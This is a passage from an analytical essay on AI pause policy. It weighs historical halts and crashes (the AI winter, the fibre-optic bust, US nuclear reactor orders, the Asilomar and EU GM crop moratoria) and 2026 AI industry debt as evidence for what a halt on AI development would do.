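Little of this fits the prediction that money from worse sources fills the gap after a collapse. Hinton had left the United States partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The money for neural networks seems, if anything, to have been less military than the money for expert systems. Neural network developers had far less to spend, as the investment argument predicts, but much of their money came from people with harmless purposes.

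### The hardware lottery

The slump may also have affected which kind of AI became dominant. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker described how research ideas can succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, even if they are no better than the alternatives. Good ideas can also fail because the available hardware and software don't suit them.

Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, a method of adjusting a network's connections in response to its errors. But training a network means multiplying large tables of numbers, and ordinary processors do this badly because data must pass between processor and memory through a single channel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), designed for video games and animation, carry out many simple operations at once,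 and in the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A paper a year later reported doing the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

The expert-system boom had favoured the older approach, symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules. Lisp and most of the specialised machines of the time suited this approach. The leading textbooks left neural networks out or dismissed them in a sentence or two. Haigh argues that when the boom ended, loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ones. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* adds that the cheap computers that replaced expert systems later gave neural-network researchers the computing power they needed.

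The AI winter looks like a case for the mirror argument, in which an interruption frees an industry from a poor path. The evidence is only suggestive, because computers would have become cheaper without the winter and the demand for GPUs came from games. The winter probably weakened the old methods, but hardware had more effect on when the new ones could overtake them. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines.

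The winning method was harder to inspect. An engineer could trace an expert system's mistake through the chain of rules that produced it, but a neural network's knowledge is spread across a vast number of connection strengths that people can't easily interpret. Someone worried about controlling AI could reasonably say that the field left the winter on a more capable but less transparent path. Nobody chose that path for its safety or could have predicted it in 1987, so it would be at most second-degree path dependence in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms.

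Today's hardware, by contrast, makes it easier to keep the present methods. Chip designers have optimised their products for current neural networks, and Hooker notes that some unconventional AI designs run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on specialised chips. She cites an estimate that a new generation of chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to produce. If today's chips were still available after a halt, researchers would have a strong reason, whoever employed them, to resume with the methods that run well on those chips.

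### The cables that outlived their owners

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet traffic they expected, but they laid far more than their customers could use. Much of the fibre stayed "dark", with no equipment sending signals through it, and the price of carrying data fell steeply. The cables remained usable even though many of their owners went bankrupt.

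Global Crossing, which owned an international network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. That August, Hutchison Telecommunications and Singapore Technologies Telemedia (ST Telemedia) agreed to pay $125 million each for a combined 61.5 per cent of the reorganised company, which valued the whole business at only about $407 million. The law firm WilmerHale (2003) noted that the sale would have saved Global Crossing from liquidation.

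Both buyers were foreign, and the government of Singapore indirectly owned ST Telemedia. The sale therefore went before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for threats to national security. After a full investigation, the president has fifteen days to announce a decision, and can block the purchase if there is credible evidence of a threat.

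The review changed who got the company:

- US security officials objected to Hutchison's ties to China, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hutchison May Drop Its Deal for Global* reported. Hutchison offered to distance itself from daily operations, but withdrew in April 2003.
- ST Telemedia (2003) took over Hutchison's share, which doubled its own investment to $250 million.
- IDT, another telecoms carrier, made a rival bid and argued that the original sale raised security concerns, according to Converge Digest. It had an obvious interest in that argument.
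- The Defense Department reportedly resisted the sale to ST Telemedia as well. Global Crossing hired Richard Perle, the chairman of a Pentagon advisory board, to help overcome the resistance, Converge Digest noted.

In September 2003 President George W. Bush announced that he would not block the purchase (Bush, 2003, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on the Decision on Investments*). The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, approved it in October. Some creditors received the remaining 38.5 per cent, leaving nothing for the old shareholders.

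The outcome partly matches the investment version's prediction, since a company indirectly owned by a foreign state took control of a valuable network at a low price. But the argument depends on the new owner being worse than the old one, and the sale doesn't show that. American officials had enough power to drive away the buyer they trusted least, though final approval came 21 months after the bankruptcy filing. CFIUS would give them similar power over foreign buyers of a bankrupt AI company, but it wouldn't protect against a domestic buyer with bad intentions, because it reviews only foreign investment.

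### How a halt differs from a crash

The AI industry collapsed in the 1980s after expert systems disappointed most customers, costing them more than they were worth. Telecoms crashed in 2001 after companies built networks for traffic that hadn't yet arrived. A halt would instead stop a technology that works and that customers already pay for. It also isn't among the three ways Senator says an AI boom can end: people lose faith in the technology, they settle on realistic uses for it, or it transforms the world as promised.

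This difference makes the prediction that money would be scarce less convincing. Investors avoided AI in the 1990s because they doubted it would earn anything. After a halt they would remember products that had earned a great deal, so they might return within months of a restart. The British decision of 1973 is probably the closest match to a halt, because a public funder made it and many researchers disagreed with it. But even that decision followed Lighthill's judgment that the research was disappointing.

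Investors would still have a political reason to hesitate, because a government that had halted AI once might do it again. Suppose a safe loan pays 5 per cent a year, and a loan to an AI company has a one in ten chance each year of becoming worthless because of a new halt. A lender would need an interest rate of almost 17 per cent to earn the same on average, since $1.05/0.9\approx1.167$. A state-owned fund might accept much less, either because it wanted the technology for its own purposes or because it expected to know the government's plans. So even if money returned quickly, it might come from different investors. This seems to me the strongest reason to take the investment version seriously, but it applies only if investors expect a second halt.

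### What AI companies owed in late 2026

The AI industry of late 2026 had far more money at stake than the expert-system companies had. The rating agency S&P expected six American companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) to spend $1.3 trillion on capital investment in 2027, nearly three times the 2025 figure. By the end of August 2026, the companies had raised more than $400 billion in debt and equity, almost all of it for AI infrastructure. These figures come from 冀 (2026), *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* ("When tech giants become shadow banks").

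For most of their history, these companies could pay for their buildings and equipment out of income. NDTV Profit's *Reverse Crowding Out* (2026) gives estimates by ICICI Bank for five of them, without SpaceX:

| Period | Capital spending as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---:|
| 2018–2021 | just over 33% |
| 2022–2025 | 45% |
| 2026 (projected) | 90% |
| 2027 (projected) | 104% |

In other words, they would spend more in 2027 than their businesses brought in. They were already borrowing heavily. In one week around the start of November, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle disclosed plans to raise over $131 billion, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). Alphabet had also issued a 100-year bond, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI debt issuance to top $500 billion by 2026* (2026).

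Világgazdaság put the year's AI debt at $500 billion, but Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, put the debt issued for data centres at more than $680 billion by October. He added that the Federal Reserve had counted over $3 trillion in leases and guarantees that did not appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. Those commitments matter in a halt because a company can cancel next year's building plans more easily than it can get out of a lease it has signed.

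### What would survive

The largest companies would probably survive a long halt. Based on ICICI Bank's figures, these five companies had an operating cash flow of about $810 billion in 2026. If they stopped building, most of the $729 billion they were investing would become available to pay debts and leases. Some of their income depends on AI and might fall, but Amazon would still have its retail business and Alphabet would still have its search engine.

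Smaller companies are more exposed, and the large ones have financial ties to them. Nvidia has promised to cover the shortfall if the assets of certain data centres lose too much value. Amazon has arranged to borrow up to $80 billion against the hardware it buys. A ban on training new models would reduce demand for chips, so lenders' collateral would lose value and Nvidia would owe money just as its sales dropped. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned in an interview that losses at one AI company could spread quickly to the rest because so many of them invest in each other.

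If a frontier company got into trouble, its suppliers seem more likely to buy it than an army or a foreign fund, because they have the cash and already have a stake. Microsoft owns 27 per cent of OpenAI. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. A long halt might then leave frontier AI in the hands of fewer, larger companies, which is a different danger from the one the investment version describes.

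Some of the physical equipment would stay useful longer than the rest. Chips lose value as better ones appear, unlike fibre, which can lie unused for years and still carry traffic. Buildings, power supplies and cooling systems would last longer than chips, and a restarted industry could reuse them with new ones. If the halt covered only the training of new models, many data centres could also keep earning money by running existing models. If prices fell as they did for fibre, newcomers could buy capacity that only the largest companies can afford today.

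AI may face a crash even without a halt. Moody's, another rating agency, found that spending on computing and infrastructure far exceeded income from AI applications. Its chief economist, Mark Zandi, said AI might be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if interest rates stayed high for more than a quarter or two. Opponents of a halt therefore can't assume that today's investors would stay without one. A halt could still make a crash more likely, and the losses would spread widely. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* linked about 40 per cent of the stock market to AI, and pension funds and insurers hold much of the debt. Their losses would press a government to end a halt early, perhaps before it had lasted long enough to become a reset.

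### Would less investment be bad?

Matt Brill (2026) suggested in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine how fast AI develops. He manages bonds for the investment company Invesco, so he has an interest in presenting lenders as important, but the mechanism is clear, because companies that can't borrow build fewer data centres and train smaller models.

Slower progress would make up for at least part of any cut in safety budgets. Suppose that developers reach a dangerous level of capability after spending a total of $C$ on making AI more powerful. If they spend $c$ a year, they reach it in $C/c$ years. If safety researchers spend $s$ a year, they will have spent $sC/c$ by then. Now let a halt leave annual capability spending lower by a fraction $a$ and annual safety spending lower by a fraction $b$. The total spent on safety before the dangerous point is multiplied by

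$$\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

If capability and safety budgets both fall by 60 per cent, the total spent on safety doesn't change, because researchers have less money each year but more years to spend it. If capability spending falls by 60 per cent and safety spending by only 40 per cent, the total rises by half. If capability spending falls by 60 per cent and safety spending by 80 per cent, the total falls by half. Lower investment therefore reduces the total only if safety budgets fall by a larger percentage than capability budgets.

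The model leaves out the falling price of chips, which reduces the money developers need to reach the same capability, so the extra years might be fewer than it implies. Money is also a crude measure of safety research, which may depend more on access to advanced models or on a small number of skilled people. But slower progress would help with writing laws and building institutions, which take time more than money.

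It is hard to say whether a collapse in investment would shrink capability or safety budgets more. Advanced models need enormous amounts of borrowed money for chips and buildings, while much safety research spends mainly on salaries, so a credit shortage should reduce capability spending first. But a company short of cash protects whatever brings in customers, and safety teams may look expendable. The AI winters can't settle the question, because the field had almost no safety research to cut at the time.

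A government that halted AI because of its dangers could also fund safety research directly, so the research would not depend on AI companies' finances. A research budget equal to one per cent of the capital spending that S&P expected from the six companies in 2027 would be $13 billion a year.

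## Nuclear power: who builds reactors after a long halt

American utilities ordered 42 nuclear reactors in 1973 and two in 1978, then none for about thirty years. Builders elsewhere kept building reactors, and by the time American companies tried again, Russia and China led the market. Of the historical cases, this one looks most like what opponents of a long AI halt predict. It supports their prediction only if the halt caused the loss of leadership. Reactors were becoming more expensive before the orders stopped, and rising costs could explain both the halt and the loss of leadership.

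### The submarine reactor

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, and a coolant carries the heat away. In the 1950s engineers tried several coolants, including gas, liquid metal, ordinary water ("light water") and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Light water became the dominant choice, although many engineers thought it inferior. Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributed this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it extensively for submarines.

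A power station on land doesn't need a reactor as compact as a submarine's. But by the time utilities were ready to buy, American manufacturers had more experience with light-water reactors than with other designs, and every sale added to it. Arthur's model of competing technologies describes this process. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water at the end of the 1960s.

Public money gave the industry its start. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study: U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 per cent of federal research and development spending just after the Second World War, and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. The commission spent around 40 per cent of its research budget on power reactors. The government also limited the industry's liability for accidents. The *Innovation Pathway Study*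 estimates that this protection was worth at least as much, up to 2005, as the commission's total spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972, but describes such estimates as highly uncertain.

The industry before the halt was therefore partly an accident of naval engineering, though not necessarily a bad industry. The rival designs never received as much development money, so nobody knows how good they would have become, and Britain's gas-cooled reactors also had serious delays. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, the evidence of a harmful, avoidable mistake is about as weak as it was for QWERTY.

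### Orders before and after Three Mile Island

The turning point for American nuclear power came about five years before the Three Mile Island accident, according to the yearly figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Many accounts instead date it to the accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
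|---|---:|---:|
| 1953–1971 | 138 | 0 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 |

In the four years before the accident, utilities cancelled nearly three reactors for every one they ordered. A government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* found that utilities put off about half of all their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 alone, and attributed the delays to worsening finances and lower demand forecasts. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40 per cent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

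The same two researchers examined the causes in an earlier analysis, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Electricity demand grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, and utilities planned for that to continue. After the 1973 oil shock, growth slowed to around 3 per cent. Utilities usually keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. Interest rates then climbed towards 20 per cent, which is ruinous for a project that takes years to earn anything. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished. A 1978 law opened electricity generation to independent companies, whose investors had to bear cost overruns that utilities had passed on to customers.

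Poberejsky and Gex (2024) give the Three Mile Island accident a much larger role, arguing that it halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the official count of operable reactors, which rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990 as utilities finished plants they had already ordered. The accident may still have made a temporary slump in orders permanent. Demand eventually recovered and interest rates fell, so without the accident some utilities might have ordered reactors again in the 1980s. Koomey doubts this, but concedes that nobody will ever be able to divide the blame exactly.

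Utilities stopped ordering reactors without a national ban. Some states restricted new plants, including California, which barred them in 1976 until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. But orders had already collapsed by then because customers were leaving, much as they would leave the expert-system companies a decade later. A government moratorium on AI, like those some countries have placed on biological research, would differ by stopping companies that still had customers.

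### Do reactors always get more expensive?

If reactor costs rise wherever people build them, the high cost of American reactors after the halt might have little to do with the halt. France is a useful comparison because it kept building through the 1980s under nearly ideal conditions. One national utility ordered standard designs under stable rules, and construction times were short. Yet in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) found that costs rose substantially. He estimated that, after adjusting for inflation, a unit of capacity cost about three and a half times as much in the reactors finished after 1990 as in those of 1974. He called this rise in costs with accumulated experience "negative learning".

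Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) reexamined the rise in French reactor costs in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, using figures that the Cour des Comptes, the French national audit office, had published since the earlier studies. They concluded that those studies had overestimated the increase. Later reactors did cost more, but costs fell when builders repeated the same size and type. On this reading, the French kept losing the benefit of practice because they kept moving to larger and newer designs.

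In the widest survey, *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found no inherent tendency for nuclear costs to rise. Because trends differed so much between countries, they concluded that regulation, reactor size and the structure of the electricity industry mattered more than experience. They also found that Three Mile Island had a distinctive effect on American costs. The Breakthrough Institute, which Nordhaus co-founded and which campaigns for nuclear power, described negative learning as an extraordinary claim in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, since people in hardly any other field get worse at a task with practice.

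Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, attacked the survey on several grounds. They were defending their own earlier work, but some of the objections are strong:

- The survey's own graphs show costs falling in the modern era only in South Korea, and those figures came from the national utility without an independent audit.
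- Some of the falling American costs came from small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, which have little in common with the large plants that followed.
- The French audit figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs. (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque relied on the same audit, so this objection touches their result too.)
- The survey used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if a builder could finish a reactor in one night.

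The last objection is easy to check with a little arithmetic. If a company spends an overnight cost $C$ evenly over $T$ years and pays interest at a rate $r$, the total when the reactor opens is

$$C\,\frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

At 10 per cent interest, a reactor with an overnight cost of $C$ costs about $1.30C$ if it takes five years to build and about $1.72C$ if it takes ten. The slower reactor is about a third more expensive, although the overnight costs are the same. One would expect a workforce out of practice to cause delays, so overnight costs are a poor measure of the damage from a halt.

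The two sides agree that a country's institutions shape its costs and that American costs rose after 1979. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) also looked at seven countries and found that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s, well before any American skills had time to decay. So rising costs helped to bring about the halt, and some of the later expense would probably have come without it. The South Korean figures, if they are right, suggest that a country that keeps building similar reactors can avoid the increase.

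### What Vogtle's builders had forgotten

The first real test of a restart came at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed no new construction between 1999 and 2011, then licensed four units in 2012, including Vogtle 3 and 4. By then, someone who had worked on the last American reactor order in 1978 at age 30 was 64.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 enters service | 2016 | July 2023 |
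| Vogtle 4 enters service | 2017 | April 2024 |
| Total cost | about $14 billion | about $35 billion |

Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and taken on much of the risk of building them, filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. A few months later the owners of the other two reactors, in South Carolina, abandoned them half built after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle survived because its owners took over management of the project and the federal government guaranteed $12 billion of their loans.

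World Politics Review's *The U.S. Nuclear Energy Revival Has a Major Blind Spot* traces the trouble to the near-complete loss of American nuclear manufacturing after the 1980s. Between 40 and 80 per cent of components failed as the project went on, and some could not be made as designed. Westinghouse had given the main manufacturing contract to the Shaw Group, a metal fabricator whose only nuclear experience came from buying a bankrupt nuclear company that had already lost its nuclear assets. IndustryWeek's *U.S. Cedes Capability for Largest Nuclear Forgings* reported that a new plant needs nearly 200 forgings, and that no American company could make the largest, those above 400,000 pounds. Companies that might have learned to make them were reluctant to invest because they couldn't tell what the government wanted.

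Chinese builders had not stopped building reactors. They began the first reactor of the same Westinghouse design at Sanmen in 2009 and connected it to the grid in 2018, taking about nine years, compared with ten for Vogtle 3. The Chinese project cost far less, but the similar delays suggest that the new and unfinished design caused much of the lost time in both countries. The American builders started four years later and could learn from Sanmen's mistakes, so the halt probably delayed them by more than the one-year difference.

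### Who sells reactors now

Piercy (2020) writes in *The U.S. nuclear supply chain* that in the 1960s and 1970s American companies supplied reactors across the world and had significant influence over how nuclear power developed abroad. They have since lost that position. Of the 52 reactors on which construction began between 2017 and 2024, 25 were of Chinese design and 23 were of Russian design, according to the International Energy Agency.

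China builds mostly at home, and its main foreign customer has been Pakistan. The largest exporter is Rosatom, a Russian state company that has built or is building reactors in Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh, India and China, often with loans from the Russian government. South Korea built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates and in 2025 signed a contract for two in the Czech Republic. Westinghouse still competes, and Poland has chosen its design.

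The change reduced American influence over the spread of nuclear weapons as well as American sales. An American company can export a reactor only under an agreement that sets conditions on the buyer. For example, the buyer needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the nuclear material supplied, since either process can yield material for a bomb. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates went further and agreed not to do either. A country that buys from Rosatom doesn't need to sign an American agreement. China has sold reactors to Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

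Opponents of an AI halt can fairly cite this as a case in which leadership passed to less democratic states. It is less clear that the new suppliers behave much worse. Russia takes back spent fuel from some customers, including Iran, so they cannot extract the plutonium in it. The United States also made an exception in 2008 by opening nuclear trade with India, another nuclear-armed state outside the treaty. American influence partly outlasted American construction, because South Korea's reactors descend from American designs, which gives Washington a say in where they are exported.

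When Westinghouse went bankrupt, the Japanese company Toshiba owned it, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield bought it in 2018. Both companies are based in countries allied with the United States, so Westinghouse's ownership didn't follow the feared pattern either.

The thirty-year American halt changed who builds reactors but left the dominant technology in place. The reactors that Russia and China export use light water, as the US Navy's did. This gives reason to doubt that a halt in one country would push an industry towards a safer design.

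### What carries over to AI

The American halt was national, so it is much stronger evidence for the fear of a partial pause than for any claim about a worldwide halt. If every country had stopped in 1979, Russia and China would have lost their builders too. Russia's industry went through a long slump after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Export orders from China, India and Iran kept some of its builders working during the slump, and the industry recovered with state money.

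A reactor takes five to ten years to build, so a builder who makes a mistake may wait a decade for the chance to correct it. AI developers train a new model in months and can test many small ones in the meantime. After a halt, both careful and less careful developers should therefore regain lost skills much faster than reactor builders do.

Governments have paid for nuclear power from the beginning and still bear much of its risk, so the states most willing to pay led reactor construction once private buyers withdrew. Private companies and their lenders, by contrast, fund most frontier AI. This difference would shrink after a long halt if lenders feared another one and governments replaced them.

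A nuclear company can keep every drawing and still be unable to build a reactor, because much of the skill lies with welders, inspectors and suppliers. AI companies also depend on unwritten skills, such as knowing why a large training run is failing, but a trained model is a file. Its owner could store it through a twenty-year halt and run it on suitable hardware the day after the halt ended. No reactor supply chain survived a halt that way. A thief or a rival state could also take the file. Factories that make advanced chips have more in common with reactors than with software.

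MPR, an engineering consultancy, assessed American manufacturers for a new generation of reactors and found them willing to expand if they got enough orders. But orders take time to turn into capacity. Congress and the president both ordered a faster expansion of nuclear power, yet the NRC's *T4 Critical Links*, the outline of a later conference session, still lists limited manufacturing capacity among the obstacles. It describes the shortage as global, so the American halt can't be the only cause.

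The amount of skill lost in a halt depends on how long it lasts and how quickly people leave. If 5 per cent of an industry's experienced people left each year and nobody replaced them, 77 per cent would remain after five years and about 17 per cent after 34 years, the time between the last American reactor order and the licences of 2012. With these figures as the carry-over in the earlier urn model, the average final share of favourable influences falls from 80 per cent to 73 per cent after the five-year halt and to 55 per cent after the 34-year halt.

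AI researchers might leave much faster than nuclear engineers did, since other software companies would hire them. If 30 per cent left each year, five years would do as much damage as 34 years did in the nuclear example. A halt that let companies keep running and improving their existing models would slow the losses. American nuclear companies likewise became much better at running reactors while they lost the ability to build them. In 1979 the country's reactors produced 58 per cent of the electricity they could have made at full power, and by 2003 they produced 88 per cent.

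## Genetic engineering: a short moratorium and a long one

Reactor orders stopped mainly for commercial reasons, but in genetic engineering people twice halted work deliberately, with very different results. In 1974 scientists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, and lifted the suspension seven months later. In the late 1990s European governments stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops. Approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow very few of these crops. The comparison helps test Barnett's fear that a temporary halt in AI would become permanent.

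### Asilomar

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a bacterium to DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and human intestines. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he paused the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

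By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had a much easier method, and had used it to put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about this at a conference took their concerns to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974 he and his committee published a letter in *Science* calling for a voluntary moratorium on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and on experiments with DNA from animal viruses. Other genetic research could continue.

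According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the committee also proposed a conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draft safety guidelines.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written for an AI safety institute, reports that everyone kept to the moratorium even though it had no legal force. That can only be true of open research. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons organisation, Biopreparat, whose scientists later used genetic engineering. Seven months of restraint elsewhere can hardly have mattered much to a programme that ran for well over a decade, but a ten-year halt might have.

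In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most voted to resume the research under strict precautions. James Watson and Cohen voted against the organisers' document. Watson had signed Berg's letter but had since changed his mind about the danger.

The NIH guidelines, issued in July 1976, matched the precautions to the danger of each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria. At the middle level of weakening, EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines still prohibited some experiments.

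The NIH paid for most of this research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Congress considered legislation but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments for several months in 1976 and then regulated them by ordinance, so the National Library of Medicine's statement that state and local proposals failed isn't quite right. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

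As scientists gained experience, they learned that the dangers were small, and the NIH loosened the rules. Grace found that by 2015 the rules placed few limits on recombinant DNA research.

### Genentech and the rules of the restart

The moratorium did not stop people from preparing to make money. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, before the guidelines were ready. Two years later, its scientists and their partners had bacteria making human insulin, which the drug company Eli Lilly began selling in 1982.

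The new rules did affect the race to make insulin. Genentech's partners built the insulin gene from chemicals, and the guidelines restricted synthetic genes less than DNA taken from human cells. A rival group at Harvard worked with natural human DNA, so in 1978 its members had to take their experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed. Rules written for safety therefore favored one method and the company that used it. This is path dependence, but only of Liebowitz and Margolis's first degree, because there is little reason to think the Harvard group would have built a better industry.

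Control also passed from publicly funded university laboratories to companies with private investors, which didn't depend on the NIH and followed its guidelines voluntarily. The moratorium probably didn't cause this change, which could otherwise be used as an argument against halts. More likely causes are that the technology had become valuable and that the US Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms in 1980. Stanford licensed its patent on the basic method to hundreds of companies, so no single company controlled the method.

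After the moratorium, the same scientists went back to the same laboratories with the same funder, but now with a set of rules that the halt had produced. Supporters of a short AI pause hope for the same result.

### Europe stops approving crops

The European Union (EU) had approved nine GM crops under its early rules. It approved no more between October 1998 and August 2003, according to the Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*, a commentary from a group that supports the technology. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe this as a political decision to wait for a more rigorous system.

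No EU body formally adopted the halt. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, and the EU replied that there was no moratorium. In September 2006, a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 until at least August 2003. The US trade office (USTR) records this finding in its case file, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

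The ruling was narrower than either side's supporters tended to suggest:

- The panel found "undue delay" in the general moratorium and in the handling of 24 of 27 individual products.
- It did not find that the moratorium broke the rules on scientific risk assessment, because putting off a decision is a matter of procedure.
- Several countries had also banned products that the EU had already approved. The panel found that these bans did lack a proper risk assessment.
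- It did not rule on whether GM food is safe.

By then approvals had resumed. The new labelling rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn. So the halt ended once the governments that imposed it had the rules they were waiting for. Even so, the panel wouldn't say that the moratorium was over. It told the EU to correct the moratorium if it still existed, according to a report republished by the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale.

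The panel had some reason for caution, because the market for imports recovered but cultivation did not. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* reported that in February 2006 the Commission could point to more than 30 approved GM food and feed products. European livestock now eat large amounts of imported GM soya. But EU farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, and they grow it mostly in Spain. The EU has approved only one GM crop for cultivation since the halt, a potato from the German company BASF, in 2010. BASF stopped selling it less than two years later. In 2015 the EU made it easier for member states to refuse GM cultivation, and more than half of them did.

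### Did the halt drive research away?

GM crop research in Europe shrank quickly. The European Commission's research centre reported in 2003 that applications for GM field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998, and that about 60 per cent of the companies it surveyed had cancelled GM projects. In 2004 the Swiss company Syngenta decided to move its GM crop research from England to North Carolina. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany, also to North Carolina. These moves resemble the predicted departure of AI research from countries that pause.

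The halt alone is a poor explanation for the moves. BASF left eight years after approvals resumed, and it blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians.

Consumers had begun to reject GM food before the halt could have affected them much. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold tomato purée made from GM tomatoes, in clearly labelled tins, and it sold well. Opinion then turned sharply against GM food, and by 1999 both chains had stopped selling the purée, although it was still legal. Governments blocked approvals in response to the same public mood. Public opposition therefore contributed to both the halt and the lack of demand, so attributing all the lost research to the halt would exaggerate its effect.

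European companies also use modified organisms to make insulin, and patients, who could see what they gained from it, accepted it with little protest. The first GM crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects, so shoppers had less reason to want them.

The cost of approval is another possible cause. An industry-funded survey in 2011 estimated that bringing a new GM trait to market cost about $136 million, of which about $35 million went on regulatory testing and registration. A large company can pay that for a crop it will sell around the world, but a university or small breeder usually can't. The money was also at greater risk in Europe, because a product could pass its safety assessment and still wait years for governments to vote on it.

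High approval costs and patents both favour large companies, and four of them, Bayer, Corteva, Syngenta and BASF, now sell roughly half of the world's commercial seed. But the industry also consolidated in the United States, which had no moratorium. Monsanto and DuPont bought many of the leading American seed companies in the late 1990s, and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. Bayer and BASF are German, so European companies kept a large share of the business even though much of the research left. A Chinese state-owned company bought Syngenta in 2017, during a worldwide wave of mergers, but the European halt had little to do with the purchase.

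The halt probably explains much of the sudden fall in field trials after 1998, because companies had little reason to test crops that governments wouldn't approve. It explains much less of what happened after 2004, because companies would have had good reason to return if demand had been strong.

American exporters also lost sales. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reports that US industry groups claimed the moratorium had cost them $300 million a year, though these groups had an interest in a high estimate. The United States also told the WTO panel that Europe's halt had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict GM products and impede research, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body.

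If so, the halt spread to other countries as well as pushing work elsewhere. Karnofsky hoped that an American law on AI training would influence other countries similarly. But the countries that copied Europe may have done so to protect their exports to it, in which case a country that halted AI would need a similarly attractive market to have that effect.

### The law on gene editing

Newer techniques let scientists change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the GM rules. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law that loosens those rules. The vote was 431 to 201, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the law as a way to get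 crops that resist pests and a changing climate.

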